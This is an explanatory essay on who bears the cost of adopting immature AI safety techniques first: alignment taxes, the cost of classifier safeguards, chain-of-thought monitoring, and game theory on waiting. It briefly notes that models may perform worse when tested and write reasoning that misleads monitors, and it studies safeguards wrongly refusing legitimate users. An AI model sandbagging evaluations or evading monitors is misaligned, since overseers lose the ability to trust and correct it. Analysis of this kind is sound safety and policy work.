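# Who pays for being first to adopt an immature AI safety technique

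## Why the first user of a safety technique pays more than later ones

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, keep adding safety measures such as filters that stop dangerous requests, monitors that watch what a model is doing, and tests that a model must pass before release. Many of these measures are so new that nobody knows exactly how well they work or what drawbacks they will have. One example is a classifier safeguard, a smaller AI system that screens the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever it judges dangerous. A developer that has just built one can switch it on this month, knowing that it will slow the product down and block some honest users, such as virology students. Or it can wait until a rival has deployed something similar and fixed the faults, and then copy the version that works.

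Waiting is often cheaper for a company than going first. This can be true even when every developer, including the one that waits, would be better off if somebody went first.

### What makes a technique immature

An immature safety technique is a method of oversight, evaluation or containment whose benefit is plausible but not yet well measured, and whose costs are still high or unpredictable. An early adopter is a developer that puts such a technique into regular use before its main rivals do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research survey that more than 100 experts worked on, describes examples of each type.

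Chain-of-thought monitoring is an oversight technique. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor reads that text for signs of deception or a harmful plan. Bengio and colleagues rate this an effective but sometimes unreliable way to spot flaws in a model's reasoning. If a developer trains its model to write harmless-looking reasoning, that reasoning may mislead the monitor.

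Developers run evaluations before release to check, for example, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. But models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed worse when tested than in other settings, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

The simplest form of containment is a sandbox, a closed environment in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by acting on computers) cannot affect anything outside. A sandbox limits harm well, but it also stops the agent from doing some of the work that customers are paying for. Sandboxes are an old idea in computer security, but they are still immature as a technique for AI agents because it is unclear how much of an agent's usefulness they remove.

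### The alignment tax and its three kinds

AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for any extra burden of making an AI system safe, compared with the same system without the safety work. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Much of the tax is not paid in money. *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, counts developers' time, extra computing and lost performance. It describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, to a maximum tax, where safety work destroys all of the system's performance and the only choices are an unsafe system or none. The first user of an immature technique has to find out where in this range it falls.

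Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post he wrote soon after ChatGPT's release.

A performance tax is the ability a model loses through safety work. If the model scores Z on a task before the work and a lower Z′ after it, the tax on that task is the difference. Leike preferred to express the tax in computing power, because that converts more directly into money. If the safer model needs T% more computation at the time of use to score Z again, the tax is T%. The tax is 100% for a model that must always write two answers and keep the better one. Leike puts it at 40% for a model that must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but counting only the extra answers, as in the first example, gives 30%.

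Development taxes are the effort and expense of the safety work itself, including researchers' time, computing and payments to people who rate a model's answers. Leike's rough guess was that the development tax for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that effort would have been about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller, which suggests that this tax is a greater burden for a small developer than for a large one.

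The last kind, the time-to-deployment tax, is the calendar time between having a trained model and having a version safe enough to release.

Leike thought that all three alignment taxes would discourage adoption even if a developer had no competitors. Customers value a weaker model less, development costs deter investment, and each day of delay loses revenue from people who would have paid for the unsafe version. Competition makes this worse, especially for the performance tax, because customers who care about the lost ability can move to a supplier that has kept it. Businesses that use a model through an API can switch suppliers cheaply, so Leike suspected that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. He concluded that companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford significant alignment taxes unless somebody enforces the same standards on everyone.

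He made an exception for AI systems that do alignment research inside a company. Such a system has no customers to lose, and if its work costs 1% of the budget for the next model, a tax of 1,000% raises that only to 11%. A developer can therefore try an expensive technique on its internal systems with much less commercial risk than on a product. Delay is still a problem, because safety research has to keep up with the models.

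Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), a post presenting his talk, distinguishes two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. Companies and governments can be willing to pay it, which means bearing the extra cost and holding a system back until it is aligned. Or researchers can reduce it until the safe version costs so little extra that developers choose it anyway. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah commented under the post that one branch of strategy and policy work is improving the ability to pay.

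An early adopter bears the full tax of using a safety technique and in doing so learns how to reduce it. But its rivals can benefit from that reduction too.

### Where the extra cost comes from

Some of the first user's extra burden is engineering work. OpenAI's alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months, according to a post by Leike. The team had to collect prompts and demonstrations, train the model on them, collect human comparisons between answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, use its predictions to train the first model further, and then have people evaluate the result. Most steps needed several rounds of debugging. By the time of the post, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three months because it could reuse much of its data and code. A rival without that code would not have saved the full six months, but OpenAI published its method in 2022, and just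 knowing which sequence of steps works must help a rival a good deal.

These savings are temporary. Leike warned that existing methods would stop working once models took on tasks that people struggle to evaluate, and that developers would then need new infrastructure. The first developer to adopt a new method would again have to build that infrastructure from scratch.

A new safeguard is also likely to make its worst mistakes early. Engineers have to decide how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. If they set the threshold too low, the classifier blocks harmless requests (false positives), and if they set it too high, attackers get through. Until real users and attackers arrive, the setting is partly guesswork. Bengio and colleagues describe a cat-and-mouse game with attackers, in which developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train a model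 against it. One crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. An early adopter gets much of this material from its own failures, while its customers put up with the false positives.

Meanwhile some of those customers leave. Leike's example was DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious restrictions, which made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions and won wider adoption. Leike pointed out that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways.

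The first user of a technique also takes the blame for its problems. In June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the safety document for its model Fable 5 that the product would silently pass some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. AI researchers complained that this would slow their field down. One of them, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, also objected to where the burden fell. He argued that the lab with the top model should stop using it for its own frontier research and leave everyone else's access alone. Anthropic soon announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Not all of the blame came from going first, because Anthropic could have told users openly from the start. Still, other developers learned, without being criticized themselves, that a hidden downgrade draws public criticism.

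That is a small case of learning spillover, in which knowledge gained by one adopter lowers the cost for others who did not pay for it. Spillover happens when a company publishes a paper, an engineer changes jobs, or outsiders watch how customers react. Developers often cause it on purpose. Anthropic states in its account of its voluntary commitments that it shares some of its research on emerging risks on two public blogs. Leike argued that researchers should share progress on alignment freely because everyone benefits from it. He is right about the benefit. A developer could protect its investment by keeping its findings secret, but then each rival would repeat the same mistakes on its own users.

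Free riding means waiting for others to pay for something one will benefit from anyway. A developer that waits for a safeguard to mature gets a cheaper version later, and in the meantime benefits from whatever protection the early adopter's work gives the industry's reputation. Each company may sincerely want the technique to exist and still prefer that another company debug it. If every company reasons this way, the technique stays immature.

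The first user of a safety technique pays more for it than later users do, but does not always lose overall. Some safety work improves the product immediately. In OpenAI's tests, people significantly preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. That comparison left out content restrictions, which are the most likely to reduce performance. A developer may also win customers by being known for caution. The difficult cases are those in which the technique mostly benefits people who are not the developer's customers.

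### Who can end up paying

The bill arrives at the developer, but it can move on from there.

The developer's owners pay through lower profits or slower growth. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview for prospective shareholders, advised watching whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. Customers pay more if the developer raises its prices. They also get slower answers and false positives, and the virology student is charged the same price as everyone else despite both.

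Rivals pay if they adopt the technique too, or if they contribute to a shared body that develops it. An insurer pays when it has covered a developer whose safeguard then fails, but it will try to set premiums high enough to cover such losses, so the developer bears part of the cost. Taxpayers already pay for some of the testing. Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, among the outside organisations that have evaluated its models.

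If nobody adopts the technique, the harm it might have prevented falls on third parties, who have no contract with the developer and are easy to overlook. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing, despite its length, says little about the risks to everyone else. This is hardly surprising, since a securities filing exists to inform investors. Chakravorti argues that AI needs a second prospectus.

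### Competition and safety spending

Economists call it a market failure when the cost of making a product excludes part of its cost to society, and Bengio and colleagues apply the idea to AI. Their example is a system that lets people create sexual images of others without consent, where the victims, not the developer, suffer the psychological and social harm. Companies have less reason to spend money preventing harms that are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace.

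Competition adds to this. Bengio and colleagues write that a company investing heavily in reducing risk may fall behind one that puts speed first, and that a developer that delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Governments can face the same trade-off if they believe other countries are not taking comparable measures. Bengio and colleagues give no figure for how much safety spending competition displaces, and the case rests more on incentives than on measurement.

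Developers could all adopt the same measures voluntarily, but each would have little assurance that its rivals were bearing the same costs. Several leading developers have adopted common measures, but Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence about their long-term effectiveness. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Outsiders have done little to check whether the companies comply, partly because most of the frameworks are recent and partly because there are no standard external audits. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had fulfilled them unevenly. These findings do not show that voluntary measures fail.

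At least one developer seems to have used this reasoning to decide which safety measures it will take alone. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will accept the other parts of "pacing the frontier", a deliberate limit on the speed of the most advanced AI development, only if the whole industry does the same.

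## Counting the cost of adopting early

A developer can hardly decide which safety measures to adopt on its own without knowing the downsides of each. Leike's three alignment taxes are a good start, but they cover only the developer's losses. A new safeguard also burdens users and draws public criticism, which doesn't appear in any budget.

A fuller account of the burden on early adopters has six items: extra computing, false positives, delayed release, lost capability, staff time, and exposure from disclosing faults. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about three safety measures to assess some of these.

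### Drawing up the bill

Each cost of a safeguard is a difference between the product with it and the same product without it, so the developer first needs to compare the two versions using the same model, the same kind of users and the same period. A cheap way to do this is a shadow deployment, in which the developer runs the safeguard on real traffic and records what it would have blocked, but blocks nothing. Because users never encounter the safeguard, the developer doesn't learn whether they would have rephrased the question, given up or left.

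Extra computing is the easiest item to measure. The developer divides the computation the safeguard uses by the computation the model needs to answer (inference, as opposed to training). The developer initially pays for the extra computing, which recurs with every request for as long as the safeguard runs.

Companies often publish a safeguard's refusal rate, the share of requests it blocks, but not its false positive rate. To estimate the false positive rate, somebody has to read a sample of the blocked requests and decide which were harmless. In ordinary traffic, where very few people want to build a weapon, the two rates should be close. On a sensitive topic they can differ, because reviewers will disagree about what counts as harmless. False positives affect users from the first day, but the developer notices only when users complain or leave.

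When a safeguard delays a model's release, the developer loses revenue and its customers wait. The cost of delay is the number of days lost multiplied by what the model would have earned per day. The number of days is harder to work out. If a safeguard takes six weeks to build, but the model would have spent four of those weeks waiting for data-centre capacity anyway, the safeguard has delayed the release by two weeks. Outsiders can't check this, because only the developer knows when it would otherwise have released the model.

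To measure lost capability, the developer gives the model the same tasks with the safeguard on and off and compares the scores. A blocked task should count as a failure, but if a weaker model answers instead, its answer should be graded on its merits. The loss affects users first, then the developer once users compare its product with a rival's.

Staff costs include the person-months employees spend on the technique and the fees for contractors and outside testers. Salaries understate the cost when the same people could have been improving the product, as AI researchers usually could. The developer pays these costs and should list them separately from running costs, since much of the work is done only once and later adopters can skip part of it.

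Losses from disclosing faults are the hardest to estimate. A developer that studies its own safeguard will find faults in it, and publishing them gives journalists, regulators, plaintiffs and attackers material to use against it. A rival that never studied its own safeguard avoids this risk because it has no findings to publish. The developer can record what follows a disclosure, such as lost contracts, legal fees and hours spent answering critics. But the big losses are rare and may come years later, so a list of possible losses with rough probabilities is better than a single figure.

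Over *n* requests, a classifier's two main running costs come to *n* × (*t* × *c* + *f* × *h*), where *c* is the computing cost of answering one request, *t* is the safeguard's overhead as a share of *c*, *f* is the false positive rate, and *h* is the cost of a false positive to the person affected. Developers know *c* and *t* and can measure *f*, but they rarely know *h*.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

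The best-documented costs are those of a type of classifier safeguard that Anthropic developed to keep its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained the classifiers on examples that a language model had written from a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden topics. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway.

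Their prototype would have been commercially unviable because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team had put protection ahead of everything else. They then wrote a much longer list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds, trained on more data and built the classifiers from a smaller model. The improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of inference.

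The 0.38-point rise in refusals amounts to 19 of 5,000 conversations, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points. It was also measured on a version that looked only for chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list of topics, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

The 23.7% figure is based on list prices. The researchers sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, which averaged about 19,300 input tokens (word fragments) and about 600 output tokens. They then applied Anthropic's public rates to the tokens that the model and the classifiers would each have used. Nearly all of what the classifiers read was input, so the overhead depends mostly on how much less Anthropic charges for input to a small model than to a large one. List prices include a profit margin, so if Anthropic's margin differs between its small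 and large models, its real overhead differed from 23.7%.

Staff time is harder to estimate. The paper has more than 40 authors, so this was not a small project. Anthropic also paid $95,000 to outsiders who tried to get past the prototype. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these testers spent about 4,700 hours on it, though they warn that the estimate may be too high. That is around $20 an hour for skilled work, so the testers probably bore some of the cost themselves.

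A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* a version that needed far less compute. They first replaced the two separate classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which reads the request and the answer together. It refused fewer requests but used 50% more compute. They then added a smaller classifier in front of it to screen every exchange and pass on only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the total. This first classifier can flag more harmless exchanges because it only passes them on for a second check and doesn't refuse them.

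In the final version, the first screen is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes while writing its answer. A probe on a mid-sized open model uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic for closer checking. Cunningham and colleagues compare the four systems below.

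| System | Computing overhead (earlier generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The earlier generation added about 23.7% to inference costs, while the production version adds a little under 1%. The comparison is approximate, since the "earlier generation" here was not quite the system that Sharma and colleagues had priced, but the drop is still large. Some of the saving had little to do with safety research. Just rebuilding the second-stage classifier on a newer small model, with a more efficient pipeline, made it three times cheaper, and a rival that had waited could have had much of that saving for free.

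In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% for the earlier generation to 0.05%. They also set the 0.05% beside the previous year's 0.38%, which makes the fall look like almost nine-tenths. But the 2025 figure came from a sample of conversations and the 2026 figure is a share of queries, and the two teams used different rules and thresholds. Most of the apparent improvement, from 0.38% to 0.073%, does not come from the new techniques.

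The last step in the table, from the two-stage version to the production version, saved Anthropic money but left users with more refusals. Computing fell to an eighth, while refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050%. Anthropic therefore saved nearly 6% of *c* on every request and added 1.4 refusals per 10,000 requests. If that small rise is real, the change is still worthwhile overall unless a wrongful refusal costs a user more than Anthropic spends on answering about 400 requests. It surely doesn't for somebody asking an idle question, but it might for a chemist who loses an afternoon and gets no share of the saving.

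### Fable 5 and the biologists

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost every question about biology. When the classifier blocked a question, a less capable Claude model answered instead, and the user saw a notice. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) explains that the company did this deliberately, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months and it preferred to give everyone else access at once. In effect, people with biology questions had to use a less capable model so that others could use Fable 5 sooner.

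Outside tests give some idea of how much early adopters lost. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, found that Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in its general index to a weaker model, most of them science questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI. Another tester, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. It published two sets of scores, one that gave credit for the weaker model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. A developer measuring its own losses should calculate both, because customers care about how good the answers are and how often they come from the model they chose.

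A fallback hurts users less than a refusal, since they still get an answer from a good model. But the people affected included patients trying to understand their lab results and students learning basic biology. At launch Anthropic conceded that its safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would frustrate some users. The founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), a news report from September, that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

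Anthropic feared what a milder classifier might let through. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere. It also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Classifiers cannot easily distinguish medical work from weapons work. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of a snake venom, and a request for help with such work looks alarming out of context. Anthropic judged that the worst case could be catastrophic and accepted a great many false positives to avoid it.

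The repair took several weeks. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to specify in detail which harmless uses to allow, and consulted experts inside and outside the company. They then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. In Anthropic's testing, the new version cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

That percentage implies that, if the mix of questions stayed the same, about 85 of every 100 biology questions that Fable 5 passed down at launch were ones Anthropic later considered safe for it to answer. This lasted about two months. Sharma and colleagues had already reported in 2025 that a fuller list of harmless topics reduces false positives, so Anthropic knew the remedy before launch and presumably lacked the time to apply it. This doesn't prove that the launch decision was wrong, but the burden on people asking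 about their own blood tests looks avoidable.

Professional biologists were still affected after August. Fable 5 continued to pass questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic described Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company also runs a verification programme that gives life scientists access to other Claude models with looser biology safeguards, so some of them now have to complete paperwork.

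### The price of readable reasoning

Classifiers check a model's inputs and outputs, while chain-of-thought monitoring checks the reasoning in between. This monitoring works only as long as the reasoning stays informative. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing or will do from its written reasoning, actions or internal state.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examines how much extra computation it would take to make models' reasoning easier to monitor. OpenAI trained a family of models, the largest with about 100 times the computation of the smallest, and ran each one at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that thinks for a long time can match a large model that thinks briefly, and it gives the monitor more to read, but it uses more computation to reach its answer. OpenAI called this extra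 computation a "monitorability tax".

OpenAI used the same name for a second quantity, the ability a developer loses by running the small model instead of spending the same computing on letting the large model think for longer. This loss is slight. The tax can therefore mean either extra computing at equal ability or lost ability at equal computing, and a figure for it is ambiguous unless it specifies which. OpenAI charted the trade-off for maths, science and coding, but trained each model only once, so the results are rough. It also left out waiting time for users, who may wait longer for a small model that thinks at length.

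OpenAI has made other sacrifices to keep its models' reasoning readable. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains that the company tries not to supervise a model's reasoning during training, because that pressure gives the model a reason to hide bad intentions. OpenAI therefore gives up one way of correcting the model. When it released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, it also hid the reasoning from users so that nobody would later press the company to tidy it up. Customers lost the chance to check how the model had reached its answer. Pachocki adds that hiding the reasoning also kept rivals from training their own models on it, so the safety technique accounts for only part of that loss.

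Following the no-supervision rule takes work, and disclosing breaches brings scrutiny. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concluded that OpenAI's investigation had removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. That is a fairly good outcome for OpenAI, but a developer that had never checked for accidental grading would have faced no review.

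The running cost of monitoring became more visible in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers for signs of misaligned behaviour, "with significant compute cost", but it gave no figure. The cost is probably large, because OpenAI's 2025 work found that bigger monitors, and monitors that think for longer, generally do better, so a developer that spends less on the monitor catches less. Anthropic's method of using little compute to screen everything and then examining a small fraction closely might help here too. OpenAI has tested a similar approach, asking a model follow-up questions about its own conduct only when a case needs deeper inspection, but it describes those results as preliminary.

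The monitoring also slowed work inside the company. OpenAI applied it to every internal use of Astra that involved tools, with an alarm that calls in staff who can stop the work. OpenAI paused any internal workload that did not meet the new safeguards until someone fixed it. It also withheld the model from general internal use at first.

OpenAI was spending more on monitoring just as the reasoning became less useful to read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Much of the decrease came from Astra writing shorter and less informative reasoning, and the gap to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, narrowed when Astra wrote more. OpenAI could perhaps recover some monitorability by making Astra reason at length, which would be a clear case of the monitorability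 tax. It released the model anyway, arguing that Astra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions.

The next burden may be delay. OpenAI has promised not to accept further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Pachocki expects general AI progress to be increasingly limited by how much confidence people have in monitoring. If he is right, losing monitorability will eventually be a far greater burden than running the monitors.

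OpenAI's candour also exposed it to criticism. Gizmodo, a technology news site, called the system card "not reassuring" on monitoring. The article drew on OpenAI's own test results and would have had much less to quote without them.

### How the bill misleads

A company that reports how much it has reduced the burden of a safety technique also chooses the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold cut in computation, but they measure it against their own exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four systems. Compared with the earlier generation, the cut is about 29-fold, which is still excellent, and the paper gives the numbers needed to calculate it. Similarly, the 85% fall in Fable 5's biology fallbacks is measured from a classifier that blocked nearly everything. If Anthropic had launched with a milder classifier and ended up in the same place, users would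 have had fewer fallbacks and the improvement would have looked smaller. To judge such claims, readers need the absolute rates before and after, on the same traffic.

Averages hide which users are most affected. Sharma and colleagues tested for this and found that their improved classifiers made more mistakes on more expert chemistry questions. They wrongly blocked 1.5% of school and college exam questions and 26% of very hard graduate-level ones. On ordinary users' chemistry questions, the classifiers blocked 3.4% of requests on top of the 3.6% that Claude itself refused, nearly doubling the total.

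A service that handles 100 million requests a day and refuses 0.05% of them refuses 50,000 a day. People would barely notice if these refusals were spread evenly across all users, but if most fell on a few thousand chemists, the product would be close to useless for that group, even though the average refusal rate would be the same. A better accounting would include the refusal rate for the worst-affected group and the share of users who have a request refused in a typical week.

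Public anger doesn't follow the average either. Anthropic built a hidden limit on AI-development requests into Fable 5 that would have affected about 0.03% of traffic, by the company's estimate in Fortune. But the people affected were AI researchers, who noticed at once and had large audiences. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that by 11 June Anthropic had apologised and admitted to making "the wrong tradeoff".

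The largest gap in these estimates is the harm avoided, for which none gives a figure. Anthropic's researchers can report how well a classifier held up against paid testers, and OpenAI's can report how often a monitor spots misbehaviour in an experiment, but neither company can count the attacks or accidents that didn't happen. A manager who sees a precise figure for the cost and none for the harm avoided will be tempted to treat the latter as zero.

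One partial remedy is to work out how much harm the safeguard would have to prevent to justify its cost. Suppose it costs $100 million a year, counting everybody's losses, and the disaster it guards against would do $1 trillion of damage. It pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by more than one in 10,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, but biosecurity experts can argue about whether it is plausible.

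## Deciding whether to adopt now or wait

A developer that knows what a safeguard costs still has to decide when to adopt it. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on inference, the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers would cost $237 million a year. The 2026 version adds roughly 1%, which would cost $10 million, so waiting a year appears to save $227 million.

Waiting is worth that much only if somebody else does the work that lowers the cost. Suppose a year of regular use by any developer cuts the overhead from 23.7% to 1%. The table shows what the developer pays for the safeguard over two years, in millions of dollars.

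| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total | Total if inference spending doubles in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 237 | 10 | 247 | 257 |
| Wait, and a rival does the work | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Wait, and nobody does the work | 0 | 237 | 237 | 474 |

If nobody does the work, the developer that waited has saved $10 million but gone a year without the safeguard, and is otherwise in the same position as before. If its inference spending has doubled in the meantime, it has instead lost $217 million by waiting, because it now has to run the inefficient version on twice the traffic. In that case, waiting saves money on average only if the chance of a rival doing the work is above about 48%, before counting any harm the safeguard would have prevented. A fast-growing company therefore has good reason to adopt early and make its mistakes while it is still small.

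Some of the cost of adopting falls as small models, and the classifiers built on them, get cheaper. This trend will probably continue whatever a developer's rivals do about safety. Waiting for a better list of harmless topics is riskier than waiting for cheaper models, because somebody has to write that list and test it on real users.

The developer could also start by running the 23.7% version on 5% of traffic. This would cost about $12 million a year and show the developer a good deal about false positives, but much less about attackers, who would keep trying until they reached the unprotected 95%.

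There is a reasonable case for waiting when a mistake would be expensive. Tan (2026) recounts in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the standard theory of investment under uncertainty favours delay when a company cannot undo its decision. This argument applies more to building a factory than to deploying a classifier, which the developer can switch off the next day. It applies more strongly to public promises and changes to how a model is trained, because these are harder to reverse.

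### The volunteer's dilemma

Everything so far depends on the chance that a rival will do the work, and the rivals are making the same calculation. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) gives the example of a driver on a busy road who passes a broken traffic signal and wonders whether to report it. The driver's call is wasted if somebody else calls, but if every driver leaves it to the others, nobody reports the signal.

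*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models such situations as a game. Applied to AI, the game has *N* developers, each of which gains *b* if at least one of them adopts a technique. Each developer that adopts loses *c*, which is less than *b*. They all decide at once, without talking to each other.

A developer that adopts gets *b* − *c* for certain. One that abstains gets *b* unless all the others abstain too. If each developer abstains with probability *q*, the chance that all *N* − 1 others do so is *q*^(*N* − 1), and abstaining is worth *b* × (1 − *q*^(*N* − 1)) on average. In an equilibrium where all the developers behave alike, the two choices must be equally good. If adopting were better, everybody would adopt, and each would then prefer to leave it to the rest. If abstaining were better, nobody would adopt, and each would then prefer to step in. Setting the two values equal gives

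*q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1)),

and the chance that nobody adopts is *q* multiplied by itself *N* times, or (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)).

Suppose the technique costs its first user $240 million and is worth $600 million to each developer, so that *c*/*b* is 0.4.

| Number of developers | Chance that a given developer abstains | Chance that nobody adopts | Chance that two or more adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
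| 2 | 40% | 16% | 36% |
| 3 | 63% | 25% | 31% |
| 6 | 83% | 33% | 27% |

The technique goes unused twice as often with six developers as with two, because each developer is so much less likely to volunteer that having more of them doesn't compensate. When nobody adopts it, the six together forgo $3.6 billion of benefits because none of them would spend $240 million. More than a quarter of the time, at least two of the six pay for work that one could have done. As the number of developers grows further, the chance that nobody adopts approaches 40%, the ratio of the cost to a single developer's benefit.

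Diekmann points out that this game, unlike other social traps, has no dominant strategy, meaning no choice that is best whatever the others do. A developer should adopt if it thinks the chance that no rival will adopt is greater than *c*/*b*, which is 40% here. This rule is probably more useful to a real company than the equilibrium, because the company only has to estimate that chance.

Several of the game's assumptions fail for AI developers, most importantly that one volunteer is enough. A classifier on one company's model doesn't protect a rival's model, and an attacker blocked by the first can move to the second. A single early adopter can share what it learns with the whole industry, but rivals must still pay to put that knowledge into practice, and some may not bother.

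The game also leaves out competition for customers. If the early adopter's false positives annoy its users, some may switch to a developer that abstained, so abstaining can be even more tempting than the formula implies. But real developers can talk to each other, act one after another, and make promises that depend on what their rivals do. Diekmann found that only the version of the game with free communication has a definite answer to what a rational player should do.

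The cost to each developer may fall as more join in. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) examines a version of the dilemma in which each volunteer's cost drops sharply as the number of volunteers grows. If the initial cost is low enough, a larger group can be more likely to get the job done. Costs could fall in this way if several developers tested the same kind of monitor and each published the faults it found.

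People don't always behave as the formula predicts either. Bergstrom and colleagues put people in groups of two to eight and gave $10 to every member but one. Any of the others could offer to give up a small sum to help that person, and one donor was enough. Some people volunteered at the first possible moment, which made sense only if they preferred to be the donor themselves. An estimated 36% were of this type when helping cost $1 and the experimenters announced the donors' names, compared with 15% when helping cost $4 and donors stayed anonymous. A company answerable to shareholders may behave differently from the people in this experiment, but some AI developers present safety as part of their purpose, and one such developer may be enough to get a technique started.

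### Waiting games and bandwagons

Developers can usually revisit the decision every month, see what others have done, and put it off again. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, studied a waiting game of this type, in which everybody values a shared benefit equally but each person privately knows what it would cost them to provide it. Those with higher costs hold out longer, so the person with the lowest cost gives in first. That is the right person to provide the benefit, but everybody goes without it until that person acts.

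A developer in this position has to compare what it loses by waiting another month with what it might save. Suppose it sees a 5% chance each month that a rival will do the work, which would save the developer $227 million. Waiting another month then saves it about $11 million on average. If a month without the safeguard costs more than that in expected losses, it should stop waiting.

The longer a developer goes without seeing anyone adopt the technique, the less willing it should be to keep waiting. If its rivals had low costs, one of them would probably have adopted by now, so the lack of adoption suggests that a rival will take longer to move than the developer had thought. If the developer lowers its estimate of the chance that a rival adopts from 5% to 2% a month, waiting another month is worth only about $4.5 million. A manager can easily draw the opposite conclusion, that the technique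 can't be worth using because nobody is using it.

The weakness of this rule is that a developer following it counts only its own losses. If the safeguard mostly protects people other than the developer's customers, the developer may lose almost nothing by going a month without it, and could rationally wait for years.

Some techniques gain value as more developers use them. A developer's score on a new test for dangerous capabilities means little until rivals publish theirs, and outside auditors can work faster if every company keeps its monitoring records in the same format. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether the benefits of sharing a standard can trap an industry in an inferior one. They found that this cannot happen if the firms have identical preferences and full information, but it can if information is incomplete. They called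 this trap "excess inertia".

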